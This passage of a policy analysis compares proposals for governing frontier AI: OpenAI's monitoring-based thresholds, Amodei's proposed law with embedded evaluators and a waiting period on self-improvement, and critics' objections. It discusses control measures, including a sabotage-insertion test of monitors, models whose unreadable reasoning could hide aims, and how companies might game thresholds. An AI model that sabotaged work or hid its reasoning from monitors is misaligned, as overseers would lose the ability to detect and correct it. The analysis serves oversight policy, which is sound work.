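OpenAI wants the main test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what a model does, but its post doesn't specify what would count as passing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this test to a November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold requires.

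One possible test is to tell a model to insert faults into its work and count how many the monitors catch. Suppose they catch 95 of every 100. If the model did a million tasks a week and sabotaged one in 10,000, there would be 100 attempts a week and about five would succeed. Whether five is tolerable depends on what the model is working on. The monitors might also do worse against a kind of sabotage the testers hadn't thought of.

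A company that doubts that humans could lose control of AI might reject the test altogether. For example, its new model might design better computer chips than any earlier one but reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Even if every chip worked and the model had never misbehaved, OpenAI's test might require the company to hold the model back because it could have hidden aims. If the company thought hidden aims were a fantasy, it would see no benefit in giving up a valuable product.

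It could also complain that the test favours developers whose models reason in ordinary words. OpenAI says that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, but that would be hard if some approaches were much harder to monitor. A company that publishes its model's weights also can't monitor the copies.

OpenAI could reply that even a company that doubts catastrophic risk needs monitoring to catch agents that hack. But that is a weak reason to require readable reasoning from a model that designs chips and has no access to outside systems.

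### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a law instead of an agreement among companies. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. The law would cover only frontier developers, and Diario TI summarises its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
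2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to advance later ones, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
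5. **Pacing.** The agency would set capability thresholds, and could block models that passed them without an equivalent improvement in safety.

The essay doesn't give values for the thresholds. Anthropic already follows parts of the plan, but Amodei describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He first defined embedded evaluators in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't tell whether the company skipped a safety check during training, but someone with access to internal records might.

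Amodei compares the legal version to bank supervision. American examiners work inside the largest banks, and because the government employs them, a bank can't replace one it dislikes. By contrast, METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under terms they negotiated with those companies. But government examiners can also become too friendly with the people they oversee. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, who had been assigned to examine Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings in which some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank.

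### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends requiring by law. He says the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Either wait would slow research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. If the work takes longer than the wait, a wait of w days delays it by:

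w × (1 − 1/s)

| How much faster research is with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | About 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore sets a company back only slightly when models improve gradually, and most when a new model would suddenly speed up research. This suits Amodei's aim of keeping AI's self-improvement from getting out of control. A company that thinks such an acceleration is unlikely can also accept the rule more easily, because it would expect to lose only a few weeks per model.

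The wait also gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next one, though this helps only if they use the time well. An agency would have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. If the trigger were a fixed improvement over the company's previous model, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models that each improved by less than that amount. Companies might also exploit the exemption for safety work, because a tool that finds faults in training software might also make training faster. An embedded evaluator who could see which model did which work would make both kinds of evasion harder.

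### Objections to the principles

Mowshowitz supports audited risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify a report that companies couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well. He thinks the company will, if necessary, submit one document to comply with the law and follow another "for real". Embedded evaluators could partly address this by comparing the official report with what staff actually do.

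He makes a similar complaint about testing. The major developers already test their models, so he worries that a legal duty to test would not constrain them. Amodei answers that regulators could block a model that failed. But regulators would need a definition of unacceptable risk that could survive a legal challenge, and the people writing it would face the same disagreements as the companies.

Mowshowitz thinks trade secrets are the reason companies haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised. A law could help by making evaluators liable for leaking secrets, as bank examiners are. It could also stop companies from using secrecy as an excuse to hide a bad finding.

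Industry opponents worry more about the speed limit and who would enforce it. In *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, Freedom Bunker doubts that China would obey a similar limit. An American developer that trained three frontier models a year and lost 20 to 30 days on each would lose 60 to 90 days a year, enough for a Chinese developer that didn't wait to close a third to a half of a six-month gap. Amodei would try to prevent this with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so the speed limit may depend on how well those work.

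Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears regulatory capture by the largest developers.

Amodei's plan addresses some of these concerns. Small companies would be exempt, individual states could set stricter rules, and courts could still hold developers liable, so the agency wouldn't be the only check. These provisions protect the public from an agency that is too weak, but they do little for a developer facing one that is too harsh or favours its rivals. A right to appeal to a court and a requirement that the agency publish its reasons would help more. The exemption also doesn't help a new company once it reaches the frontier and has to comply.

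Critics also doubt that Anthropic wants what its chief executive proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. According to Diario TI, TechCrunch pointed to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws and that became known only a month before Amodei argued that states should be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its position, but the next bill it supports will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay.

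### If one major developer kept disputing the hazard

The four texts ask companies to agree on different things:

| Text | That loss of control is a hazard | How likely it is | What evidence should count | Which safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Enough to assess it | No | Each company chooses its tiers | Each company justifies its own |
| White House Accord | No, only that models shouldn't hack | No | No | Only that audits should take place |
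| OpenAI's limits | Yes | Likely enough to justify holding a model back | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei's law | Companies needn't agree, but legislators must | Legislators must think it likely enough to act on | The agency decides | The agency decides |

The Accord would survive disagreement about the hazard, because Huang signed it while disputing the hazard. Of the proposals, it would also do the least to change how he or anyone else behaves.

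The Code would survive in Europe. A developer that thought loss of control was absurd would still have to assess serious risks under the AI Act, but it could propose a limit so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. The standard would weaken unless the AI Office regularly rejected such limits. The developer could also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, citing the regulatory environment.

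OpenAI's limits probably wouldn't last as a voluntary agreement. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but if one large developer refused, they would be at a disadvantage again. Companies might still monitor their agents for hacking and publish comparable perplexity scores, since publishing scores wouldn't commit them to anything. But if the holdout reached a threshold and couldn't read its model's reasoning, it would have no reason to stop.

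A law based on Amodei's principles wouldn't need the developer's consent, but Congress would have to pass it. The developer could lobby against it, and in September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. If the law passed, the speed limit would be easier than the pacing rule to enforce against a sceptic. Once an agency had decided that a model was subject to the wait, an inspector would only have to check what work the model had done and when. To apply the pacing rule, the agency would have to judge whether safety had improved as much as capability, and the developer could dispute that judgement for every new model.
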